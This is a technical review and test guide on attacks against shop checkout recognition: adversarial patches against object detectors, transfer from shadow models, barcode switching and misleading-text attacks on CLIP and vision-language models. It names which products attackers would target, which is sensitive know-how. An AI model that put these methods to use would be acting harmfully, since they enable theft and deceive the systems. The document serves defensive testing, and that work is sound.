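A computed patch hid 82% of the snacks from Faster R-CNN, but random noise hid 66%, so the patch's design added only 16 percentage points, compared with 57 for YOLO v5. Most of Faster R-CNN's failures on snacks came from an ordinary weakness that any busy sticker could expose. Noise achieved almost nothing in the creating and altering attacks, so nearly all of their effect came from the design. Altering failed completely against Faster R-CNN on fruit.

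For the physical tests, Na and colleagues mounted a webcam over a shelf and used only the YOLO v5 detectors. The snacks were real and the fruit were realistic replicas. They chose five products at random from each set to carry or stand beside the printed patches, and five target products for the creating and altering attacks. They measured success over 150 consecutive frames in each case.

| Attack | Snacks | Fruit |
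|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Creating | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 10.1% | 10.2% |

All three attacks also worked when printed, though mostly less well than on a screen. A random-noise patch on one snack caused errors in four of the 150 frames, and one on a fruit caused errors in two. These rates are far below the 34% and 39% in the digital tests, so covering the label can't explain the hiding results for those two products. Na and colleagues report no such control for the other products on the shelf, some of which may have been easier to obscure.

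The physical test was smaller than its frame count suggests. The webcam recorded up to 30 frames a second, so 150 frames can be as little as five seconds of video. Consecutive frames of the same packet under the same lamp are almost identical, so together they provide little more evidence than one frame about what would happen with another packet or on another day. The hiding averages are therefore based on about five independent cases for each set of products. They show that printed patches can work in a shop-like setting, but they are a poor estimate of how often patches would work in a particular shop.

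The importance of a frame-by-frame success rate also depends on how the store's software combines frames. If the software misses a product in 69% of frames, it still detects it in the other 31%, and some systems may need only a few of those frames to charge for it.

### Weak products behind a low average

The average success rate of 10% for altering attacks understates the risk for some products, because results varied widely. In the digital tests by Na and colleagues, the success rate of creating attacks reached 79% for one snack and 100% for one fruit. Altering attacks reached 53% for one snack and 59% for one fruit but failed for other targets. Results also varied by product in the physical tests, where the products that were easy to imitate were largely the same ones as in the digital tests.

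Suppose a detector can recognize ten products. An altering patch succeeds in 90% of attempts when it imitates one of them, 10% when it imitates another, and none when it imitates any of the other eight. The average success rate is 10%, close to the result on the shelf. A thief who chose a target at random would usually fail, but one who knew which product was easiest to imitate would succeed nine times out of ten, provided that product was also cheap.

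In an altering attack, the weak product is the one that wrongly appears on the bill. A shop that tests only its expensive goods could miss this weakness. Champagne may be easy to recognise and still be at risk because the detector too readily identifies items as a certain brand of crisps. In the physical creating tests, a few target products could be falsely detected beside most of the products on the shelf, so one weak product can cause false readings in many places.

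YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN were weak on similar products despite their different designs, so the cause must lie partly in the products or their training images. Replacing the detector while keeping the same images may not help much. Na and colleagues suspect that the models learned fragile features, which work on the training images but change easily with rotation or noise. Guesmi and colleagues list a related explanation for adversarial examples in general, that the training images contain too few of an object's features. They add that researchers have not agreed on the cause. A shop can test whether its training images are part of the problem by adding more varied images of a poorly recognized product, retraining the detector and repeating the test.

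Knowing what a product looks like helped the attacker only a little. The patches tended to take on the colours of the product they imitated, so Na and colleagues tried rewarding this resemblance directly. The altering rate for snacks rose from 16.5% to 18.0% at best, and the creating rate for fruit from 44% to 48%. The small size of these gains matters because a shop can't hide the colours of goods on open display.

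### Patches made on another model

In the results above, Na and colleagues had full access to the detectors. To imitate an attacker without that access, they computed patches on Faster R-CNN and tried them on YOLO v5. They then tried patches computed on a shadow model, a larger version of YOLO v5 that they trained on the target's outputs. The table gives the digital success rates against the same YOLO v5 target, again for the stronger of two patches.

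| Attack and products | Random noise | Patch from Faster R-CNN | Patch from shadow model | Patch from the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, snacks | 34% | 50% | 72% | 91% |
| Hiding, fruit | 39% | 56% | 65% | 95% |
| Creating, snacks | 0.3% | 1.3% | 12% | 35% |
| Creating, fruit | 0.6% | 0.8% | 21% | 48% |
| Altering, snacks | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 18% |
| Altering, fruit | 0.8% | 1.3% | 10% | 23% |

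Hiding still partly worked on a different model, at about 16 points above noise, but creating and altering almost stopped working. Even for the three easiest targets, the patches from Faster R-CNN succeeded in at most 4.4% of cases. Hiding probably transfers better because it only has to prevent a correct answer, and models with different designs can fail on the same clutter. An altering patch has to supply the cues for one particular product, and these depend more on the model.

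With the shadow model, the attacks regained much of the success they had lost in transfer. For the three easiest fruit targets, the success rate rose to 45% for creating and 26% for altering. Na and colleagues conclude that repeated queries to a checkout system can become a security problem.

Their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from those queries. The shadow model and the target were both versions of YOLO v5, while the other surrogate was Faster R-CNN, so the gain could have come from the shared design. The target was also almost perfectly accurate on these images, so training on its outputs would have produced much the same model as training on the correct labels. Testing a third surrogate, the larger YOLO v5 trained on the correct labels without queries, would have separated the two explanations.

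If the queries caused the gain, a shop could respond by limiting how often outsiders can query the system. But if the shared design caused it, an outsider who knows which family of detector the vendor uses could do nearly as well without any queries. The outsider would then mainly need labelled pictures of the products, many of which are in the shop's own catalogue.

### Whether the results carry over to newer detectors

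YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN are old designs, but researchers have been slow to move to newer ones. *ALLUDE* (2026), which introduces a system for running configurable attack tests, reports that researchers typically optimise attacks against legacy detectors and demonstrate them on a single kind of object, usually a pedestrian, vehicle or traffic sign. Results on newer detectors therefore mostly come from outside retail, and they are clearest for hiding attacks.

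Newer versions of YOLO seem to resist patches somewhat better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 detectors still found people when attacked with patches computed on each detector itself. Average precision under attack was 22 out of 100 for YOLOv2, 46 for YOLOv5 and 65 for YOLOv7. Some of this rise may reflect better detection in general, since newer versions usually score higher even without an attack. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) found YOLOv8 slightly more resilient than YOLOv7 when patches changed the reported state of traffic lights, and attributes this to better training techniques.

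A newer design doesn't guarantee this, however. Many recent detectors use a transformer, an architecture that relates all parts of an image to one another instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. Deformable DETR, a detector of this type, had the worst result of the 11 in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, with an average precision of 5. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), the transformer came out best. An attack that used only the detectors' scores suppressed objects in 59% of cases on the transformer YOLOS, compared with 78% on YOLOv5 and 90% on Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different transformers and gave the attacker different knowledge, so they don't contradict each other. A buyer still can't infer from the word "transformer" in a product description that a system is safer. (The second attack also needs numerical scores,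 and a trolley that displays only a product name doesn't provide them.)

Evidence on transfer is mixed too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO versions as recent as YOLOv9, and between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which also attacks pedestrian detectors, reports strong transfer within a family of detectors but weak and uneven transfer between families. The strong results need not contradict the weak transfer in the mock store, because both pedestrian studies concern hiding, which also transferred in part between the product detectors. They give no reason to expect better transfer for creating or altering, where the patch has to imitate one product among many.

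Some of the newer transfer results are hard to interpret because they lack a comparison with noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied patches made for image classifiers to detectors, with and without added image noise. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision fell from 36.9 to 33.6 with the patch alone and to 20.9 with patch and noise together. With both, YOLOv8's score fell from 36.7 to 15.9 and YOLO11's from 45.7 to 25.5. The comparison doesn't include images with noise alone, so the noise rather than the patch may have caused most of the larger drops. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for older detectors also mislead transformer-based classifiers, but left comparison with random noise and tests with printed patches to future work.

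Hiding attacks remain a realistic concern for a shop with a current detector if the attacker knows the model, and perhaps if the attacker knows only its family. It is less clear whether creating and altering attacks work on current product detectors. *Fool the Stoplight* offers one hint, because its attacks changed the labels that recent detectors assigned. A patch meant to turn red arrows into green ones also caused errors among other green arrows, which look much alike. Flavours of the same yoghurt may be equally easy to confuse, but the snacks in the mock store were too distinct to test this.

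Systems that identify a product by searching a catalogue need separate tests. They usually still have to find the product in the image first, so a hiding attack could work much as before. An altering attack would have to move the list of numbers that represents the image closer to another product's entry than to the correct one. Adding products to the catalogue may change the risk even if the model stays the same, because a new entry can lie closer to an expensive product than any existing one.

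### A test plan for a shop's own system

A shop can't estimate its own risk from these averages, so it needs a test with its own products, cameras and software version. The test should include the most expensive goods, the cheapest goods that an attacker could imitate, and groups of look-alikes. The camera positions, lighting and settings should be the ones customers normally encounter. The shop should leave making the patches to the vendor or an independent laboratory under contract, and it can check that the method and controls are sound.

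Each product needs to be tested with the computed patch and with at least the three controls already described for a suspect sticker (no sticker, a plain one and a random pattern). In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) subtract the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one and call the difference the attack gain. A shop can also subtract the failure rate with the random pattern from the rate with the computed patch. The random pattern's rate was high for Faster R-CNN in the hiding tests.

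The tester should count placements instead of frames. One placement means putting the product down, letting the system reach its final answer and removing the product. If a patch fails in all of 20 independent placements, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails in all of 60, the limit is 5%. Making 60 placements for each combination of 20 products and three of the conditions would require 3,600 placements, or 30 hours at half a minute each. This is not excessive for a large retailer. Hofman and colleagues recorded 1,700 videos for the 17 patch attacks in their smart-trolley tests.

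Digital tests can reduce the work by showing which products need the most placements, since the weak products in the mock store were largely the same on the screen and on the shelf. But they can't replace the physical test. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches on seven objects, such as a book and a road sign, and compared the results with predictions made by pasting patches into images with software. Over all views, the printed patches succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with a predicted 52%. For close-up views at a steep angle, they succeeded in 0.19% of cases, compared with a predicted 60%. The overall figures were close because errors in other views went in the opposite direction. A shop should therefore also physically test a random sample of the products that appear safe in digital tests.

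The test also needs to cover attackers with several levels of knowledge about the model, because testing only one level can't show how much keeping the model secret protects the shop.

| Patch computed on | What the result indicates |
|---|---|
| The shop's own model | The worst case, for example after a leak |
| A shadow model trained on the system's answers | The risk from somebody who can query the system many times |
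| A public model of the same family, trained separately | The risk if only the type of detector becomes known |
| A public model of another family | The risk from an outsider with little information |

The second and third rows provide the comparison missing from the mock-store study. If their results are similar, limiting queries will probably achieve little. If the first row is much worse than all the others, the company should protect the model file as it does other sensitive data. For the last row, the tester should try more than one surrogate.

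Results should list what the system reported for each product, along with both scores and the size of the box. Recording an error only as "wrong" is too coarse, because a missed bottle, a bottle read as milk and a bottle read as a more expensive wine affect a shop differently. The size of the box can also reveal a poor imitation. In the mock-store study, when a patch away from any real object made the system detect a product, the box was often no larger than the patch.

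A price-weighted loss turns these results into money. For product i,

added loss = Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) × (pᵢ − pⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the share of placements in which the system reads product i as product j with the computed patch, cᵢⱼ is the same share with the control sticker, and p is the price. A missed product counts as a reading with a price of zero. In the invented results below, each patch is meant to make the product register as a €1 item, the control never causes an error, and a failed attempt leaves the correct price.

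| Product | Price | Success rate | Average loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky | €30.00 | 4% | €1.16 |
| Coffee | €9.00 | 60% | €4.80 |
| Cheese | €6.00 | 10% | €0.50 |
| Yoghurt | €1.50 | 66% | €0.33 |

The average loss per attempt over the four products is €1.70. Multiplying the average success rate (35%) by the average gap between the real price and €1 (€10.63) gives €3.72, which is too high because the patch rarely works on the whisky. An attacker who knows the results would choose the coffee, where the loss is €4.80. Yoghurt matters least, although it has the highest success rate. A report to management should therefore give the loss for each product and name the worst one, with the average as a supplement.

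The formula applies where the camera sets the price. It counts a creating attack as a gain for the shop, because the bill includes a product the customer never took, so the tester should list these overcharges separately as harm to customers. The result is a loss per attempt. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many attempts to expect, so an estimate of annual loss would depend on a guess.

The shop should decide before the test which results would require action, such as a loss above €2 per attempt for any product when the attacker has only a public model. Otherwise it may be tempted to use a good average to excuse a bad result for one product. A list of weak products would be useful to a thief, and Na and colleagues advise keeping outsiders from learning which products these are. A software update, a new package design or a new cheap product can create a weak point that the earlier test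 didn't cover, so the contract should provide for repeating at least the affected part of the test.

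## Testing against altered labels, switched barcodes and misleading text

Barcode switching, altered labels and misleading text require neither the expertise nor the model access needed to compute an adversarial patch. In barcode switching, the scanner correctly reads a valid code that belongs to another product. An altered label omits the details that distinguish a product from similar ones, or shows the wrong details. Misleading text causes a model to identify an object by words in view instead of by the object's appearance. A shop should test for each kind of manipulation separately because they exploit different parts of the system, and a combined test would not show which part needs fixing.

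### Barcode switching

The patent *Weight check for verification of ticket switching* (2024) describes three forms of barcode switching, which it calls ticket switching. A shopper may stick a cheap product's barcode on an expensive product, put the expensive product in the cheap product's packaging, or cover it with a cheaper item so that the scanner reads the cheaper item's code. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Menschen klauen an Selbstbedienungskassen* ranks barcode switching as the rarest of the self-checkout deceptions it lists.

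After a sticker swap, the product still looks like itself, so comparing the code with the camera image can reveal the mismatch. If the product is in the wrong packaging, the image matches the code and the comparison doesn't reveal the substitution, so the patent adds a weight check.

Goncalves (2011), in *UPC substitution fraud prevention*, patented a system that stores images and visual features of each product to check whether a scanned barcode belongs to the item. A later patent application, *Identifying Barcode-to-Product Mismatches Using Point of Sale Devices* (2023), describes the process in more detail. An overhead camera photographs the item as it passes over the scanner, and the till looks up the scanned code. The software then extracts the item's shape, its size and a list of numbers representing its appearance from the image, and compares each with the stored values for the scanned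 product. If they don't match, the system can alert an employee or stop the sale.

In one version, the item raises an alert only if it fails all three comparisons. A stricter rule would raise an alert if it failed any of them. Suppose each comparison wrongly accepts 30% of switched items and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, and the errors are independent. The lenient rule would then catch 34% of switched items and flag about one honest item in 8,000. The strict rule would catch 97% but flag 14% of honest items. Real errors are not independent. Two flavours of the same yoghurt, for example, share a shape and a size, so the strict rule would catch fewer switches between such products than this calculation suggests.

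A patent describes a design but isn't evidence that it works well. Vendors' claims need similar caution. Shopic's *How Computer Vision is Rewriting the Rules of Retail Loss Prevention* promises immediate detection of switched barcodes, but a buyer needs to know what share of switched items the product catches and what share of correctly scanned items it flags.

Honest shoppers can trigger a mismatch by scanning quickly. The software has to pair each code with the right image, and in the 2023 application it can do this by requiring the two to arrive within a set time of each other. According to the weight-check patent, people skilled at scanning may pass several items over the scanner at once. If the scanner misses one, the system may report a switched barcode, and the shop may accuse an innocent customer or employee.

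### A worked mismatch check

In an invented example, a shop sells packs of ordinary tomatoes for €2.00, organic tomatoes for €3.50 and strawberries for €4.50. The camera's model gives each product a probability. The till prompts the shopper if the scanned product's probability is below 0.20 and another product's is above 0.60. The second condition prevents prompts when the image is too poor to identify anything.

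| Item presented | Barcode scanned | Ordinary tomatoes | Organic tomatoes | Strawberries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Ordinary tomatoes | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.88 | Prompt |
| Ordinary tomatoes | Ordinary tomatoes | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | No prompt |
| Organic tomatoes | Ordinary tomatoes | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 | No prompt |
| Ordinary tomatoes with a green discount sticker | Ordinary tomatoes | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.09 | Prompt |

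The rule flags the strawberries, which would have cost the shop €2.50. It misses the organic tomatoes, a €1.50 loss, because the two kinds of tomato look almost the same and the model splits the probability between them. In the last row, an honest customer gets a prompt, presumably because the model has learned to associate green labels with organic produce.

The shop could prompt whenever a product other than the scanned one ranks first, which would catch the organic tomatoes in the third row. But suppose the model ranks "organic" first for 60% of organic packs and 40% of ordinary ones. If ten of every 1,000 packs scanned as ordinary tomatoes are really organic, this rule would produce six correct prompts and 396 false ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the image shows too little difference between the two kinds. Treating both as "tomatoes" would remove the false prompts,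 but the shop would then need another way to detect this switch.

Look-alikes also cause many of the errors in measured results. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* tested 190 models on 409 grocery products. When the best model failed to rank the right product first, that product was still in its top five about three-quarters of the time. If a till used this model to question every scan where the scanned product didn't rank first, it would question 23% of honest scans. Accepting any scanned product in the top five would reduce this to 5.5%, but the till would then miss a barcode switched for one from any of the other four products. The model wasn't trained on these products, so a system adapted to a shop's own range should do better. But the test used front views, which a checkout camera often doesn't get.

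In a trial in more than ten Polish Lidl shops, the camera recognises an apple and the shopper selects the variety, according to Spider's Web's *Lidl pokaże, jak bardzo ci nie ufa. Nowe zabezpieczenie w sklepach* (2026). Selecting a cheaper variety therefore causes no mismatch. Entering a Lego set as an onion, an example from Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, is much easier for the system to detect.

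### Covered, damaged and changed labels

Suppose a model adds up evidence for two flavours of yoghurt. The brand, pot and lid contribute 6 points to both, and the strip that names the flavour adds 2 points for vanilla. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities,

P(vanilla) = e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88

If a sticker covers the strip, both scores are 6 and each flavour has a probability of 0.50. The 6 shared points cancel out, so strong evidence for the brand doesn't help identify the flavour. A blank sticker is enough to cause this, because it only has to hide the information that distinguishes the flavours.

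If the vanilla strip is instead replaced with one from a strawberry pot, the 2 points go to strawberry, and the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. A tester can often tell the two cases apart by the scores, because covering a detail tends to spread the probability over several similar products, while replacing it tends to raise the probability of one wrong product. This doesn't always work, since a model may default to one of the similar products whenever the label is unreadable.

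The closest measurements are of accidental loss of detail. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of products in photographs without quality problems. This fell to 75% when a photograph was blurred, badly framed or rotated, and to 69% when it had more than one of these problems. Curved labels on cans also reduced accuracy.

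These figures show that even capable models depend on a clear view of the packaging. They don't predict the error rate for a covered label at a checkout, because the models had to name each product without a catalogue to choose from and blur affects the whole package. Garg and colleagues also give six examples that sighted people can recognise but none of the four models fully identified. Even if an employee can easily read a damaged label, the camera's model may not be able to.

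Discount stickers complicate the check because many carry a new barcode with the reduced price. Sticking a second code on a product is physically the same as switching its barcode. The till must link the new code to the original product, or the check will compare the image with the wrong catalogue entry or with none at all.

Redesigned packaging creates mismatches without any change to the barcode. The catalogue in the grocery retrieval study consisted of short text descriptions that emphasised colour, shape, brand and size. If a blue box turns red, its description is wrong until someone updates it, and every honest buyer of the new box may get a prompt. These mismatches would probably involve one product and start at all tills within a few days, whereas a switched barcode affects one transaction.

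### Why some models follow words

Misleading text works because of how some models learn to connect images with language. The best known of these models is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the web (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*). As in a catalogue search, CLIP compares lists of numbers. An image encoder turns each picture into a list, and a text encoder does the same for each text. Two lists are more similar the more closely they point in the same direction.

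Training takes the pairs in batches. In a batch of four pictures and four captions there are 16 possible combinations, of which four are correct. The training process adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the four correct pairs and lower that of the other 12. For picture i in a batch, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

where vᵢ is the picture's list, tⱼ is the list for caption j, s is their similarity, and τ is a number that controls how sharply the model separates close scores. The loss is low only if the picture is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. The full training loss also includes the same calculation in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures.

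A picture captioned "iPod" may show the device, its box or an advertisement with the name in large letters. Recognising the device and reading the name both help the model match the picture with the caption. Training therefore gives photographs of an iPod and photographs of the word "iPod" similar representations, because both are matched to the same caption.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers put a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an unlabelled apple has a similarity of 0.30 to the text "apple" and 0.18 to "iPod". With τ set to 0.05, the model gives "apple" a probability of 92%. Adding the label changes the similarities to 0.26 and 0.31, and the probability of "apple" falls to 27%, even though the apple is still in full view.

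CLIP's image encoder is also part of many larger vision-language models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the weakness to particular components of the encoder that carry an unusually large share of the information about words. Changing those components made several larger models more accurate when misleading text was present, which suggests the models inherited the weakness from their encoders.

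### Measurements on vision-language models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with real photographs. The team used 1,162 pictures, each showing an everyday object beside a note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they digitally covered the writing with the note's own colour, much like the plain-sticker control for patches. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. The table gives the share of correct answers.

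| Model | Blank note | Note with misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP chose the word on the note about twice as often as the object. Across 99 models that match images with text, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. The larger models that generate answers were mostly more resistant, perhaps because their language component can compensate for a weak image encoder. But size did not guarantee resistance, since a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 71%, below the 85% of a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

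GPT-4o's small drop may not mean that the problem has almost disappeared in strong models, because these notes carried words unrelated to the scene, such as "taxi" beside a clock. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four models on the same photographs and on a second set of images, for which a vision-language model had chosen misleading words to suit the context.

| Model | Handwritten, unrelated words | Words chosen by a model |
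|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 4.5% |

The two sets contain different images and questions, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But in a sample of 600 cases from three test sets, two of the models averaged 88.9% accuracy without the misleading words and 57.1% with them. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their font or contrast, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the words or making them meaningless raised it to 86.6%, so most of the effect came from what the words meant. Lu and colleagues also found that text unrelated to the question had much less influence. A discount sticker showing only a price should therefore mislead a product recogniser less than one that names a product, although the researchers tested neither.

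Misleading text can continue to affect a system after the text is out of view. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that used CLIP to find a requested object, and placed stickers with that object's name in the rooms. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 runs, which they selected from 1,199 because the robot often failed without any attack. The robot stored the wrong identification in its map of the house and kept using it after the sticker was out of view. A cashierless store could have the same problem if it adds an item to the virtual cart after one confident reading and never checks it again.

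A web search found no published test of a misleading-text attack on a retail product, and the existing results on other objects don't establish how well one would work. A package already carries its own name, often in large print, so a model can use correct text as well as the object's appearance to identify it. This could make the attack harder than it was on an unlabelled apple. But shop products are also far more alike than a clock and a taxi, so a small shift in the model's scores may be enough to make it confuse two of them. The models in both text-attack studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

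Newer models read labels well. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested whether models could use labels to find a named product in pictures of shelves. Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were right on 93% or 94% of front views. None of the labels were misleading, so the study doesn't show how well these models resist misleading text. A shop can't avoid the risk of being misled by text simply by choosing a model that ignores writing, because look-alike products may differ only in a word.

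### Which shop systems are exposed

| System | Switched barcode | Altered label | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Till with a barcode scanner only | Exposed, no image to compare | Affected only if the barcode is unreadable | Not exposed |
| Detector with a fixed product list | Catches clear mismatches, misses look-alikes | Exposed | Probably little exposed |
| System built on a vision-language model | Catches clear mismatches, misses look-alikes | Exposed | Exposed in principle, untested on products |

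The barcode-switching entries in the lower two rows apply only if the system compares each scan with an image. Item-counting cameras don't make this comparison, and trolleys that identify products without scanning don't use barcodes.

Iranmanesh and Liu say that a detector without a shared representation of images and text isn't susceptible to misleading words, but they inferred this from its design and didn't measure it. A detector with a fixed product list doesn't link the letters "iPod" to the device they name. It may still learn a brand's lettering as a visual pattern, so another brand's logo on a package could cause errors. Tests of this effect belong with the tests of altered labels.

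Systems that search a catalogue need closer attention because the best model in the grocery retrieval study belongs to the SigLIP2 family, which also learns from pairs of images and texts. In the tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, an older and smaller SigLIP model fell from 99.2% to 81.4% when the notes carried misleading words. It did better than the CLIP model in the table, but a drop of this size would matter at a checkout. Replacing the catalogue's text descriptions with photographs wouldn't necessarily help, because the same encoder would still process the writing in the camera image.

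A shop often can't tell from a product description which kind of model a system contains. The vendor should state whether any part of the system, including the image encoder, was trained on image-text pairs. If the vendor doesn't know or won't say, the shop should include misleading text in its test.

### What to vary and record

To test barcode switching, the tester should choose pairs of products that range in similarity from different categories to two versions of the same product. The tester should scan each pair with the correct barcodes as well as switched ones, because a system that prompts on every scan would catch every switch. The tester should also vary how quickly the items pass the scanner and whether one or several pass at once. At least one trial should put a product in another product's packaging, to show the shop the limit of its image check.

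Altered labels call for a range of honest conditions before any deliberate ones:

- the shop's own discount stickers, in each size and colour it uses, with and without a new barcode;
- labels with tears, creases, moisture or faded print, and curved labels that the camera sees from the side;
- old and new packaging side by side, since shops often sell both for several weeks;
- promotional sleeves, multipacks and supplier stickers that cover part of the usual design.

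The misleading-text test needs two controls, the blank sticker from the patch tests and a sticker with meaningless letters, which looks like writing but has no misleading meaning. These invented results show the number of errors in 60 placements of two products.

| Sticker on the package | Jam | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Blank | 3 | 31 |
| Meaningless letters | 4 | 33 |
| Another product's name | 29 | 35 |

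The jam and the shampoo have similar error rates when the sticker carries another product's name, but for different reasons. The model recognises the jam easily unless the sticker names something else, so the wrong name is causing the errors. With the shampoo, any sticker covers the label that distinguishes it, and the wrong name adds almost no further errors. More training images with partly covered labels might help with the shampoo, but they would do little for the jam unless some also contained misleading words.

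For every trial, the tester should record the scanned code, the catalogue entry it led to, and the top five products with their scores. The tester should also record the time between the scan and the image, whether the system prompted, and the price difference. In the text trials, an error counts as evidence of a misleading-text attack only if the model returned the product named on the sticker. If it returned a different product, the sticker probably hid visual detail used for recognition.

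Testers should count prompts on items that no one has tampered with separately for each condition. A system might prompt on 1% of undamaged packages and 30% of those with a discount sticker. If one package in 50 has such a sticker, the overall rate is still only about 1.6%, even though customers who buy reduced food get a prompt for nearly one in three of those items.

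## Testing against changes in light, viewpoint and surroundings

A recognition system can misidentify an unaltered product because the model's scores also depend on light, viewing angle and surrounding objects. Most changes in these conditions are accidental. A shop should measure their effect first, since it can't recognise a deliberate change without knowing how the system behaves in dim light or with a dusty lens.

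### Ordinary changes in the scene

Glare can make part of a shiny label as bright as the camera can record, which erases the print there. *SLAP*, a study of projected light by Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), describes how a camera raises its sensitivity in dim light, which adds small random changes to the pixels from frame to frame. If somebody knocks the camera, it films products from an unfamiliar angle and may cut off the edge of the checkout.

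Dirt on the lens mixes a fixed colour into part of every image:

recorded value = (1 − α) × scene + α × dirt

where α is the opacity of the dirt, from 0 to 1. If two shades on a label have brightness values of 0.60 and 0.40, dirt with an opacity of 0.3 reduces the difference from 0.20 to 0.14. Large shapes survive this easily, but the small print that separates two flavours may not.

*Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores* (2025) reports that certain arrangements of objects in a retail space made the software detect a person who wasn't there and keep identifying this false person in later frames. A new seasonal display could presumably cause the same error in a camera system that tracks shoppers.

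Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* that most methods for detecting shoplifting assume fixed conditions and often raise too many false alarms in real shops. They used six cameras in a working American shop and retrained their models once or twice a day on recent footage. The retrained models did better than the unchanged ones in 91.6% of comparisons. But the footage of normal shopping covers only ten consecutive days, so the study can't show how well retraining works when the season changes.

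### Training on single products, testing on full baskets

Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train a model and those it processes in the shop. The best-known measurement in retail comes from the RPC dataset, introduced in *RPC* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2019). They put each of 200 products alone on a turntable and photographed it with four cameras at every 9 degrees of rotation, which gave 53,739 images. For the 30,000 checkout images used for testing, they placed random selections of these products, about 12 items at a time, on a white board under a single overhead camera.

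The design reflects a real constraint, since a shop or vendor can photograph each product once and use the pictures in every store, but can't photograph every combination of products a customer might buy.

Wei and colleagues count a basket as correct only if the software gets every product and quantity right. They trained the same type of detector on four sets of images, all derived from the single-product photographs.

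| Training images | 3–10 items | 10–15 items | 15–20 items | All baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single products | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Products pasted into artificial baskets | 18% | 7% | 3% | 9% |
| The same baskets with realistic light and shadows | 63% | 43% | 31% | 46% |
| Both kinds of artificial basket | 73% | 55% | 42% | 57% |

The first detector was trained on at least 160 views of most products but still failed on almost every basket. Pasting products together in the training images helped a little, and adding realistic light and shadows helped far more, so crowding was only part of the difference between the training images and the baskets.

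The best detector's mean average precision was 0.966, but only 57% of baskets were correct. Both figures can be true because errors accumulate over a basket. If the software handles each item correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole basket of *n* items right with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 95.3% and *n* at the middle of each basket-size range, the formula gives 73%, 55% and 43%, almost exactly the measured results. The larger baskets therefore seem to have failed mainly because they contained more items, and not because crowding made each item much harder to recognise.

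Results on this dataset depend heavily on which images the developer used for training. *Enhanced Self-Checkout System for Retail Based on Improved YOLOv10* (2024) used only the checkout images and divided them at random into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The training and test images share the same board, camera and kind of basket, which removes most of the shift. This is a reasonable test for a shop that can collect training images at its own checkouts, but a buyer can't compare the result with the table above. When a vendor quotes an RPC score, it helps to ask how it divided the images.

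The problem seen in the RPC study's older detectors persists in newer systems. In *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, a baseline ranked the right product first for 54% of real product images, while a model trained specifically to connect catalogue photographs with shop images reached 81%. *PRISM* tested a general image-text model on images from real stores with blocked views and uneven lighting. The model ranked the right product first in 23% of cases, and in nearly half of all cases the right product wasn't among its top 35.

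None of these results shows the separate effect of glare, dim light or a moved camera. All of RPC's checkout images use the same board and camera setup, and the newer tests change several conditions at once. A shop therefore has to measure these effects at its own tills.

### Cast shadows and projected light

Some researchers have changed the light on purpose to make a model err. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists eight physical attacks that use light, five targeting image classification and three targeting road signs. The only checkout attacks it lists are the printed patches in the two studies by Liu, Wang and colleagues.

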